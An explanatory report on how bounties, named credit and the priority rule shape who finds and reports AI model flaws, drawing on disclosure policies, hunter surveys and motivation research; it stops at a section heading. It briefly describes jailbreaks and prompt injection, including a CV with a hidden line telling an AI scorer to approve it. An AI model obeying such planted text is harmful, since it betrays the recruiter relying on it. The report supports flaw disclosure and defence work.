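# How credit and recognition systems shape who finds and reports AI model flaws

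## What counts as an AI flaw and what a reporter can gain

AI companies test their models before and after release, but a model with millions of users will be used in ways that no company's staff thought to test. People outside the companies, including academics, professional security testers, hobbyists and ordinary users, therefore find many of the problems. A reporter is anyone who tells a developer or a public body about such a problem. Some companies pay reporters, some publish their names, contest organisers award prizes, and academics can turn a finding into a paper, but many reporters get nothing. Most of these arrangements come from ordinary software security, whose established practices only partly fit AI models. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, count some thirty years of such practice.

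### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards

Flaw is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source reporting form of the same name, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have caused harm. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They differ mainly in who uses them, since safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". In practice, the conditions are called a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit them and a hazard if no attacker is involved. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses to people who ask in good faith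 is a hazard. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. A chatbot has a vulnerability if a stranger can get it to reveal another customer's messages.

Because the 2026 definition includes the word "implicit", a reporter can appeal to a policy that nobody wrote down, which admits more reports and more disputes. Cattell and colleagues had earlier defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and they wanted developers to write that intent and scope down. Under their definition, whether a report is valid depends largely on the developer's own documents. Software security uses a narrower definition than either. The CVE programme, which runs the public international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, counts only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring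 model that marks down one group of applicants can therefore be badly flawed without having a vulnerability in this sense.

Two kinds of flaw, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A user who gets a polite chatbot to swear at him has jailbroken it, though OpenAI (2026) cites rude language as an example of a jailbreak too minor to reward. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions, and developers take it far more seriously. In a prompt injection, outside text enters the model's input alongside the developer's instructions, and the model treats that text as an instruction too. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI system to score CVs.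 An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the system to approve it for interview.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Blue41, a security project at the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as stealing data. The label can affect whether a flaw is in a programme's scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw for which the programme accepts or pays for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found prompt injection in scope in 10 of the 14 policy entries that dealt with it, but jailbreaking in only 3 of 11.

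### The path of a report

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a software vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. Reports about AI systems go through much the same phases, and the reporter can lose credit at almost every one.

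Problems with credit can start at discovery, because the person who finds a flaw may not be the one who reports it. Many people post jailbreaks on social media without reporting them, and a stranger may then file the report.

The same finding can earn money or only thanks, depending on which channel receives it. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 vendors had no public reporting channel. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for valid flaw reports within a published scope, while 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying. The rest gave little more than a contact address. Eight vendors, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI-specific problems to a separate form or address that offered no reward. OpenAI has since opened a bounty for safety problems, and its staff may move a report between that programme and the older security bounty.

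The recipient then triages the reports, which means sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate, and giving each valid one a severity that often determines the payment. A duplicate is a valid report of a flaw that someone else has already reported. The person who submits one usually gets nothing under the priority rule, the convention that all credit for a finding goes to whoever was first. The company that judges a report also pays for it and owns the product being criticised, and the reporter rarely has anyone else to appeal to.

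Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bounty, launched in 2023, promised credit for a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change." Under that wording, an accurate report that passed triage still earned no acknowledgement if OpenAI decided not to fix the flaw.

Credit becomes public at disclosure. A CVE record, which is an entry in the public catalogue, can name the finder. In its policy on these records, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and then agrees a timetable with them. It credits reporters publicly, by name or alias, in its advisories, release notes and CVE page, but only if they request it. It generally creates no CVE record for problems on its own servers and excludes jailbreaks altogether. Names can also appear less formally in a hall of fame hosted by Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes. The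 security contact file on OpenAI's website links to it.

### Why model flaws are harder to credit than software bugs

The reporter of an ordinary software bug can usually identify a version of the program and an input that makes it fail every time, and the vendor can later identify the patch that fixed it. Model flaws often cannot be reproduced this reliably or matched to a specific fix.

Model output is probabilistic, so an input that works once may fail on the next try. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour recurs at least 50% of the time. That rule is workable for triage, but it excludes rare failures, some of which matter. If a behaviour appears in one attempt out of ten, a triager who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it and may well reject a truthful report.

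Repeated errors do not prove a flaw either, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call for no more than an update to the training data. A report of an easy way to get messages past the filter is useful. They see no fixed threshold between an error that a developer cannot tolerate even once and a pattern that shows up only across billions of cases, so each case requires its own judgement. Both sides can abuse this. A reporter can assemble outputs that look damning but show only the known error rate, and a vendor can dismiss a real flaw on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

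It is also hard to tell where one model flaw ends and another begins, because, as David C points out, there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Two people may reach the same forbidden answer with differently worded prompts, and whether that counts as one flaw or two determines who gets paid. In ordinary software, a shared fault in the code often settles the question, but a model may have no such fault to point to. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood a reporting system, and suggested using software to compare reports by meaning instead of exact text.

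Many flaws carry over from one developer's model to another's. A reporter who wants every affected company to know must usually write to each of them, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. Someone who reports a flaw to only one company may see another person credited for it elsewhere. If a product is built on another company's model, the reporter may not know whose model it is, and the company that sells the product may be unable to change the model.

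It can also be hard to say whose report led to a fix. A developer may have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or redefine what it is for, and the improvement may come in a new version that reflects thousands of examples from many sources. OpenAI used to argue, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, that problems with model security are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." Its 2026 safety bounty is more open, but OpenAI still looks for "discrete remediation steps" when a harm falls outside the listed categories. Some flaws may have no complete fix. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases that programmers can prevent by keeping data and commands separate. Language models don't separate the two internally, so he expects that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. When a developer changes a model that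 runs on its own servers, users often cannot see which version they are using or go back to the old one, so a reporter whom the company turned away loses the means to prove that the flaw existed.

These difficulties affect some flaws more than others. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' policies put an AI vulnerability in scope 91% of the time when they defined it by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data from another. The counts are small and describe written policies, not decisions on actual reports. Still, they suggest that a clear consequence helps a reporter more than a clear mechanism. A data leak has the same consequence whether the attacker used a database command or a cleverly worded prompt. A harmful answer is much harder to get accepted because it has no victim yet and there is no agreed line between misuse and ordinary use.

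### Where reporters can turn

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most widely discussed reporting systems, including ones run by developers and public agencies as well as independent databases. Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports, 9 provide a route to public disclosure, and 8 share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

| System | Covers | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Sharing and coordination | Fields in form |
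|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google AI bounty | Own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI content report | Own systems | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | No | No | Yes | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | No | Yes | 53 |
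| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | No | Yes | No | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | Yes | No | 19 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | No | Yes | No | 10 |
| OECD framework | Any | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

The OECD entry is a common framework that some governments use internally, and the public cannot yet submit reports through it. A short form is easy to complete but often omits information needed for triage, such as the model version or whether the reporter used the website or a third-party product, while a form with 53 fields takes an unpaid volunteer an evening.

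Between June and August 2025, the same team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen came from universities, nine from AI developers, and the rest from incident databases, safety groups, coordination bodies, bounty platforms and policy organisations. The security researchers among them used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. In discussions with AI flaw researchers, Longpre and colleagues found that many did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or which channel suited which flaw. Even fewer AI researchers had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The paper gives no count for "many", and the experts came mostly from North America and Europe. Ordinary users probably know the channels no better, since the people consulted were specialists.

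The consultation's questions concerned the fields, wording and routing of a form, and the comparison of the 12 systems did not cover what a reporter receives. The results help explain why reports fail to reach the right people but provide little evidence about why anyone writes one, a limit that matters more for the study of rewards.

### The 2025 proposals and safe harbor

The FLARE-AI form grew out of a broader plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 34 authors from machine learning, security, law and policy. It proposed three changes: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected.

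Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a standard report that would identify the system and the time, explain the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the report would also state how often they appear across relevant prompts, so the triager could test a rate instead of a single screenshot. Companies would offer "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports, route them to developers, hosting services and public agencies, and set a suitable delay before publication.

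The legal protection is a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to take action against good-faith researchers who follow its rules. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and these bans, read broadly, cover much ordinary testing. Under the proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that do not. Although a safe harbor pays researchers nothing, it may bring in reports from people whose fear of a lawsuit would outweigh any bounty.

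FLARE-AI puts part of this plan into practice. A reporter fills in one form, with as few as six required fields, and can send it to many developers, databases and coordinators at once. CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and several developers helped design it. Whether it raises the number of reports or speeds up triage is an open question that its creators list as future work.

### Rewards, supply and honesty

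A reporter who gets through all this can hope for five kinds of reward, sometimes several at once:

- Money, chiefly from bug bounties. A reporter who looks for flaws in order to collect bounties is a hunter, though slow replies and disputes over severity are as much a part of hunters' complaints as pay.
- Named credit in an advisory, a CVE record or a hall of fame.
- Rank, a place in a public ordering of reporters.
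- A prize from a contest or public testing event, which unlike a bounty runs for a limited time.
- Publication as a paper, talk or blog post. A confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids the reporter to publish what was found, can take this one away, sometimes as the price of being paid.

Whether a reward works depends on the supply and honesty of the reports it brings in. Supply means how many reports arrive, which flaws they cover, and who sends them. A bounty that doubles the number of reports by attracting more about website flaws does little to improve the model behind those websites. Honesty means whether a report is truthful about the flaw's existence, how severe it is, whether it is new, and who found it. A report can be truthful about some of these and not others, as when someone copies a real and serious jailbreak from another person's post and submits it as their own.

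Higher pay for severe flaws should draw more skilled people to look for them, but it also gives every reporter a motive to call a flaw severe. A strict demand for proof screens out invented findings, along with some true ones that appear too rarely to demonstrate on request. Companies see the false reports that take up their staff's time, but they have no record of the true reports that finders decided not to send.

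## Who looks for flaws and why

People who find flaws do not always report them, and they may search for one reason and report for another. CERT/CC points out that finders do not necessarily see themselves as security researchers. Someone may probe a chatbot for fun and write to the developer only after hearing about a bounty. A full-time bounty hunter may come across a dangerous flaw outside any programme's scope and report it without being paid.

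A motive is intrinsic if the person enjoys the activity or finds it interesting, and extrinsic if the person does it for something else, such as pay or a job. Reputational motives are extrinsic because the person wants other people's good opinion. Concern about harm is harder to classify, because the person wants a result but gains nothing from it. Some researchers count it as intrinsic, and others list it separately as altruism.

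HackerOne, a bounty platform that competes with Bugcrowd, surveyed its users for *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021). Asked why they hack, 85% said to learn and 76% said to make money. Half had found a bug that they did not disclose, but only 19% had withheld one because the company offered no bounty. More had done so because the company had been unresponsive or difficult (27%) or because there was no channel for reporting (27%). In Bugcrowd's survey of over 2,000 hackers for *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65% had withheld a vulnerability because they saw no clear way to report it, and 85% said that reporting a critical one matters more than making money from it. Both companies sell reporting channels, so they have an interest in these results, and respondents can easily say that they put duty above pay. Still, money seems to affect whether people look for flaws more than whether they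 report them.

### What bounty hunters want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) studied people who hunt for bugs in ordinary software. They first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, and condensed the answers into 54 factors in four groups: choosing a programme, challenges, benefits, and useful platform features. Then 159 hunters rated every factor on a seven-point scale. Finally, they interviewed 24 hunters, drawn from both surveys, for an average of 43 minutes each.

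The team did not average the ratings, since that would assume that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is as large as the step from "very" to "extremely". They looked only at which of two factors a hunter had rated higher. A Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank players from the results of their games, turned these comparisons into a "worth" for each factor, written π. The probability that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* is then

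π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*).

The worths in each group add up to 1. With ten benefits, a benefit of average importance would score 0.10.

| Benefit of bounty hunting | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 |
| Legal safe harbor | 4 | 0.118 |
| Flexible hours and place | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 |
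| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 4 | 0.013 |

Money ranks first among bug hunters' motives, with learning close behind. By the formula, a hunter would prefer money to learning 53% of the time and money to reputation 80% of the time. Eight of the 24 interviewees said that something else mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that pay nothing because bugs are easier to find there.

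The two columns of numbers differ for safe harbor and reputation. Few hunters thought of safe harbor, which is legal protection, until they saw it in the survey, but they then rated it fourth, and six interviewees would not consider a programme without it. Hunters thought of reputation quite often but gave it a low score. Akgul and colleagues suspect that hunters notice reputation because platforms display it prominently, not because it benefits them much.

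When bug hunters chose between programmes, scope ranked above expected reward (0.156 versus 0.120), because most interviewees thought a wide scope meant more bugs to find. If people who attack AI models reason the same way, a developer might attract as many of them by accepting more kinds of flaw as by paying more for those it already accepts.

The hunters were mostly young men. Of the 159 who rated the factors, 147 were men and two were women, and 124 were under 30. Sixty-four lived in South Asia, 23 in Europe, 22 in North America and 18 in the Middle East. More than half spent under ten hours a week on bounties, and only 12 reported earning $75,000 or more a year from them. All 24 interviewees were men.

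Most of the 159 respondents probably came from a list of 586 hunters whom the team messaged because each had a recent public bug report. That creates survivor bias, because the sample largely excludes people who never managed to start bounty hunting or who gave up, for example over unpaid duplicates or slow replies. The ranking therefore describes what keeps active hunters at work, and is weaker evidence about what would attract anyone else.

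### What people who attack language models want

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each for further names. They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into categories, and stopped recruiting when new interviews added little. They gave few exact counts, and by "most" they mean more than 14 of the 28.

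Most interviewees attacked models in their own time and mainly for intrinsic reasons. They were curious about what a model would do, and they found the results funny. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. For non-professionals, an attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Some interviewees had extrinsic motives. A few belonged to company red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and one hoped the hobby would lead to such a job. Many mentioned social credit, and one recalled a post that about 100,000 people had seen.

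These motives affect where people disclose the flaws they find. One interviewee wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its models under control. A private report would defeat that purpose, since the company could quietly fix the example and carry on. Someone who attacks models for laughs needs an audience, which a private report does not provide. People posted most of the jailbreaks of the time straight to social media, where others copied and adapted them. Interviewees were careful to credit each other, and one insisted that most of the examples in their own blog post came from other people. Nobody was paid for finding a flaw first, so they lost little by being honest about who had found what.

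The interviews also predate OpenAI's first bounty, so the interviewees could hardly have named bounties as a motive. They didn't mention cash, but they might have accepted it. The researchers looked for people who posted in public, so they were less likely to reach anyone who reported flaws privately or told nobody.

### Whether hunters and model attackers are the same people

Both groups are overwhelmingly male. At least 24 of the 28 model attackers were men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve non-male practitioners, but only four agreed to talk. Bounty hunters, however, need technical skills that take years to learn, whereas anyone who can write can attack a chatbot. The 28 attackers included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. At least eight had a doctorate.

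Some people who attack AI models are also bounty hunters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by a new defence. Applicants could describe themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters, and a "non-trivial proportion" said they were full-time hunters. However, 399 of those invited came through Anthropic's bounty for model safety, where one would expect to find hunters. Some hunters will clearly attack models if a company pays them, but we can't tell from these figures how many model attackers would call themselves hunters.

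Bugcrowd's 2026 survey suggests that most hunters still specialise in something other than AI. Network and infrastructure security was among the strongest skills of 64% of respondents, and software security was among those of 62%. AI was not among the five most common answers, although 51% counted it among the most valuable skills. Most respondents (82%) use AI in their work, but usually to find ordinary bugs. The respondents closely resemble the hunters Akgul and colleagues studied. Of those surveyed, 94% were men, about nine in ten were under 35, and more came from India than from any other country.

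Ordinary users are a much larger group. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. In mid-2024, about a quarter had deliberately tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give. Since about 36% of the adults in the initial sample were weekly users, roughly one UK adult in eleven had attempted a jailbreak in this loose sense. Their reasons were split almost evenly between exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120).

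Hardly any of these people would call themselves jailbreakers, and Grosse and Ebert did not ask them whether they had told the developer. A novelist who finally gets a model to write a gory scene has no reason to see that as a flaw or report it. A bounty does little to encourage reports from people who do not know they have found anything. A report button next to the answer might do more, though it would also collect complaints from users who just disliked a refusal.

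Women made up 42% of the weekly users and 26% of those who had tried to get round a refusal, but only 5% of the hackers in Bugcrowd's survey. The samples come from different countries, so the comparison is rough, but far more women attempt jailbreaks than you would expect from a bounty platform's membership.

Publication can motivate academics to look for flaws. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people, several of them students, who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. The interviewees had publicly released datasets and articles about their methods. A student with a thesis to finish may value a publication more than a bounty, and may turn down a bounty that comes with a confidentiality agreement.

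### Who is missing and what they might notice

For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups who look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Most were women, and all lived in North America or Europe. Eight described sexism, three racism and three sexual assault, directed at themselves or at someone close to them. Five struggled with the cost of training. Other obstacles affect every newcomer but are harder on people with less money and fewer contacts. Five were frustrated that they could not tell whether a company would acknowledge a bug. One of them had joined a bounty programme that promised payment and then refused it, calling the finding merely informational.

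Three interviewees used online aliases to hide their identities, one of them so that nobody would know she was a woman. Such people cannot safely accept recognition from a hall of fame that requires real names. Credit under an alias is safer, but it is harder to use on a job application. Everyone in the study had managed to enter the field, so the study has the same survivor bias as the study of bounty hunters and probably understates the barriers.

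Fulton and colleagues argue that a uniform group of searchers will have blind spots. They did not compare the flaws that different groups find to test this, but there is some evidence from research on AI models. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted chatbot conversations by topic. The conversations came from an earlier Anthropic red-teaming exercise, a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable.

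| Topic | Flagged by users | DEF CON event | Anthropic exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 13% | 3% |
| Account passwords and security | 3% | 12% | 0.2% |

The testers looked for what an attacker would want, while users complained about what went wrong in daily life. A programme that relies on security specialists is therefore likely to receive many reports of leaked data and few of bad advice, even if bad advice affects more people.

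This gap reflects what the organisers asked participants to look for as well as who took part. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models to measure how the wording of instructions affects attack success. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included formal definitions of harm. The attackers in these simulations were AI models, so the size of the effect may differ for people. But if organisers ask only for leaked card numbers, a more varied group of testers will do little to uncover bad medical advice.

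The case for involving different people is stronger for stereotypes, because outsiders may not recognise them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to those from universities in the capital. Participants used their own experiences of discrimination to work out how to expose the same prejudice in a model. The work caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but it also gave them a sense of agency as protectors of others. Each received $38 for a session of two hours or more. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show how much other testers would have missed. However, the paper cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations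 as more harmful than outsiders did.

Bounty hunters are nearly all young men, but many live in India, Bangladesh, Egypt, Pakistan or Nigeria, and most speak more than one language. They may be better able than a developer's own staff to find failures in Bengali or Arabic, if the programme accepts such reports. Some organisers have designed bounties around a particular harm. Longpre and colleagues list early examples, including Twitter's bounty on its image-cropping algorithm and Queer in AI's bounty on bias against queer people.

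### Whether payment weakens other motives

If many people attack models out of curiosity or concern, a developer that starts to pay them might weaken the motives they already have. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. For a bounty to reduce the supply of reports in this way, four things must be true:

1. People already search or report without payment.
2. Payment changes what the activity means to them. They may feel that someone else is now in control, conclude that they must be doing it for the money, or lose the satisfaction of having done a favour.
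3. This loss is greater than the extra effort that the money buys.
4. Newcomers who come for the money do not make up the difference.

The interviews by Inie and colleagues support the first premise for model attackers. The best-known support for the second comes from laboratory experiments. Deci (1971), in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, paid students a dollar for each puzzle they solved in one session. In the next session, when they were not paid, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before the payments began. The groups were small and the effect was statistically weak. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, found a clearer effect among nursery-school children who liked drawing. Children who drew to earn a promised certificate later chose to draw about half as much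 as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one. Since a promised certificate had this effect, a promised place in a hall of fame could in principle reduce interest too.

Both experiments measured interest after the rewards had stopped. While a bounty is running, the third premise matters more, and the amount of money seems to be decisive. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) had students answer test questions for different sums. Those who earned a tiny amount per correct answer did worse than those who earned nothing, but students on higher rates did better than both. A token bounty may therefore work less well than a sincere thank-you.

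Other researchers dispute how common crowding out is. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled about a hundred experiments and found no general loss of interest. Interest fell mainly when people expected a tangible reward for doing the task, however well they did it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) responded with a review of 128 experiments, which found that tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks and praise increased it. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, found that American blood drives attracted more donors when they offered gifts, even though blood donation had long been the standard example of generosity that payment would undermine. Some of those donors would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby. Bounties could likewise draw hunters away from other programmes without increasing the total number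 of searches.

There is little direct evidence on whether payment erodes other motives for reporting flaws. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that bounties were enjoyable as a hobby but would lose their appeal as a full-time job. Three quarters of the hackers in Bugcrowd's survey agreed that hacking is becoming more about money than curiosity or fun. This could be because payment eroded those motives or because it attracted new people who cared more about money. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people before and after a developer began to pay, which none of these studies did. The high scores for both money and enjoyment suggest that the two can coexist, at least among hunters who have stayed.

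Payment might also discourage sharing. The early jailbreakers improved each other's prompts in public, but if only the first reporter is paid, someone who posts a half-finished idea may lose the payment to whoever finishes it. Yet 22 of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said the community often shares information despite the competition. However, six of Fulton and colleagues' 16 interviewees had trouble getting others to share what they knew. Established hunters may not be as open with everyone as they are with each other.

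### How much reputation matters

Reputation ranked ninth of the ten benefits in the study by Akgul and colleagues, so halls of fame and leaderboards seem unlikely to motivate hunters much. The low ranking is more striking because the hunters sampled had public bug reports and Twitter accounts, and so should care about reputation more than most.

Surveys may understate how much status motivates people, because few like to admit that they want it. Wording makes a large difference. In Bugcrowd's survey, 29% said they hack "for recognition", but only 5% chose "clout/street cred", a less respectable term for much the same thing. The other rewards on offer also matter. Among HackerOne users who worked on programmes that pay nothing, 57% did so partly to build their reputation on the platform.

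A more serious problem is that hunters often want a reputation as a means to something else. Many bounty programmes are private and open only to invited hunters. Five of the interviewees said that their reputation brought them invitations, and nine said that companies do not take hunters seriously without a reputation. When hunters rated the features of bounty platforms, private invitations scored 0.107 and the reputation system only 0.043. A hunter who wants a good reputation solely for the invitations will rate the invitations highly and the reputation system poorly, even though they would lose the invitations without it. Hunters may also want a reputation because it helps them get jobs. Career benefits scored nearly twice as high as reputation, and 48% of the hackers in Bugcrowd's survey said that hacking had helped them get a job.

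So the low score is good evidence that few hunters work for reputation for its own sake, but not that a developer could stop giving credit without losing reports. Credit may matter most to beginners, who struggle to build a record of valid reports because companies won't listen to them until they have one. It also discourages reporters with good reputations from exaggerating, since they have more to lose, but gives those without one more reason to claim someone else's discovery.

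## The priority rule: credit for the first finder only

Most rewards for reporting a flaw, whether cash or reputation, go only to the first person to report it. Scientists have followed the same priority rule for centuries, and sociologists and economists have studied how it affects them. The arguments they make for the rule also apply to bug bounties, but several depend on conditions that AI models do not meet.

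### Priority and multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert Merton began the modern study of the rule in 1957. A scientist who publishes a result can't charge others for using it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) opens with a passage in which Merton wrote that the only property right left is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. Newton and Leibniz fought so bitterly over who had invented calculus because this recognition was all either of them could own, even though the answer made no difference to mathematics.

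By 1961 Merton had collected 264 cases of "multiples", discoveries that more than one person made independently. He concluded that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that "singletons", which only one person ever makes, are the ones "requiring special explanation", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. Many apparent singletons may be multiples whose other finders left no record, since Hill and Stein note that scientists often abandon a project once someone else has published it.

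In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) gave the usual explanation for multiple independent discoveries, which is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He added that this idea had itself been rediscovered many times, and that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery.

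Several people can easily find the same flaw in a popular AI model, because thousands get access on the same day and many start from the same public collections of prompts. If someone else would have found a flaw a week later, a bounty for the first report gives the developer one more week to fix it. That week may still be worth a lot, since the next finder might be a criminal.

### The economic defence

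Merton thought that science would suffer if it repeatedly gave credit to the wrong people, but he did not make clear how. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David supplied an answer, which Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, restate. It has four premises:

1. Any number of people can use a finding without using it up, so society gains most when the finder shares it.
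2. Nobody can reliably observe how hard a researcher works. If a university paid for effort, a lazy researcher could claim to have tried hard and failed. Rewards must therefore depend on results.
3. Once the winner has announced a result, nobody can tell how close the others were, because they could copy it and say they had got there independently. It is therefore unsafe to reward second place.
4. Researchers can claim credit only by disclosing what they found, so those who want credit have a reason to disclose it, and to do so before their rivals.

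Rewarding only the first finder encourages both effort and disclosure. It also puts all the risk on the researcher, who may work for years and come second. Barba Navaretti and colleagues consider this inefficient, especially for people without private means. Universities reduce this risk by paying a salary for teaching, and being first also brings promotions and prizes.

A separate defence concerns what people choose to work on. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, one of which everyone agrees is more promising. If each chemist picks that method, the community has nothing to fall back on if it fails.

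In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is then the chance that the method succeeds divided by the number of people using it. Suppose there are *N* chemists, *n* of whom use the first method. Let *p*₁(*n*) be the probability that the first method succeeds with *n* people working on it, and define *p*₂ in the same way for the second. One of the *n* chemists gains by switching if

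*p*₂(*N* − *n* + 1) / (*N* − *n* + 1) > *p*₁(*n*) / *n*.

As more chemists choose the better method, each one's chance of winning the prize falls, until the worse method becomes attractive. If adding workers quickly raises either method's chance of success, the chemists split roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. With success probabilities of 60% and 30%, about two thirds would use the first method and one third the second. The selfish chemists can therefore do better as a community than the high-minded ones.

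*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) develops this into a general defence of the rule as a way to allocate researchers among projects. The argument also depends on the premise that any success after the first brings society little additional benefit. For example, a second person who works out the same molecule adds little if the first result is right.

None of these authors thinks the rule always works. Kitcher shows that everyone can get stuck on one method if the alternative yields almost nothing until several people have joined it, since no one gains by being the first to leave. A laboratory director who can move a whole team may solve this. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite a model by Dasgupta and Maskin in which competing teams still choose projects that are too similar. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) also investigates how the rule might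 fall short of its promise.

### Duplicates as the priority rule with cash attached

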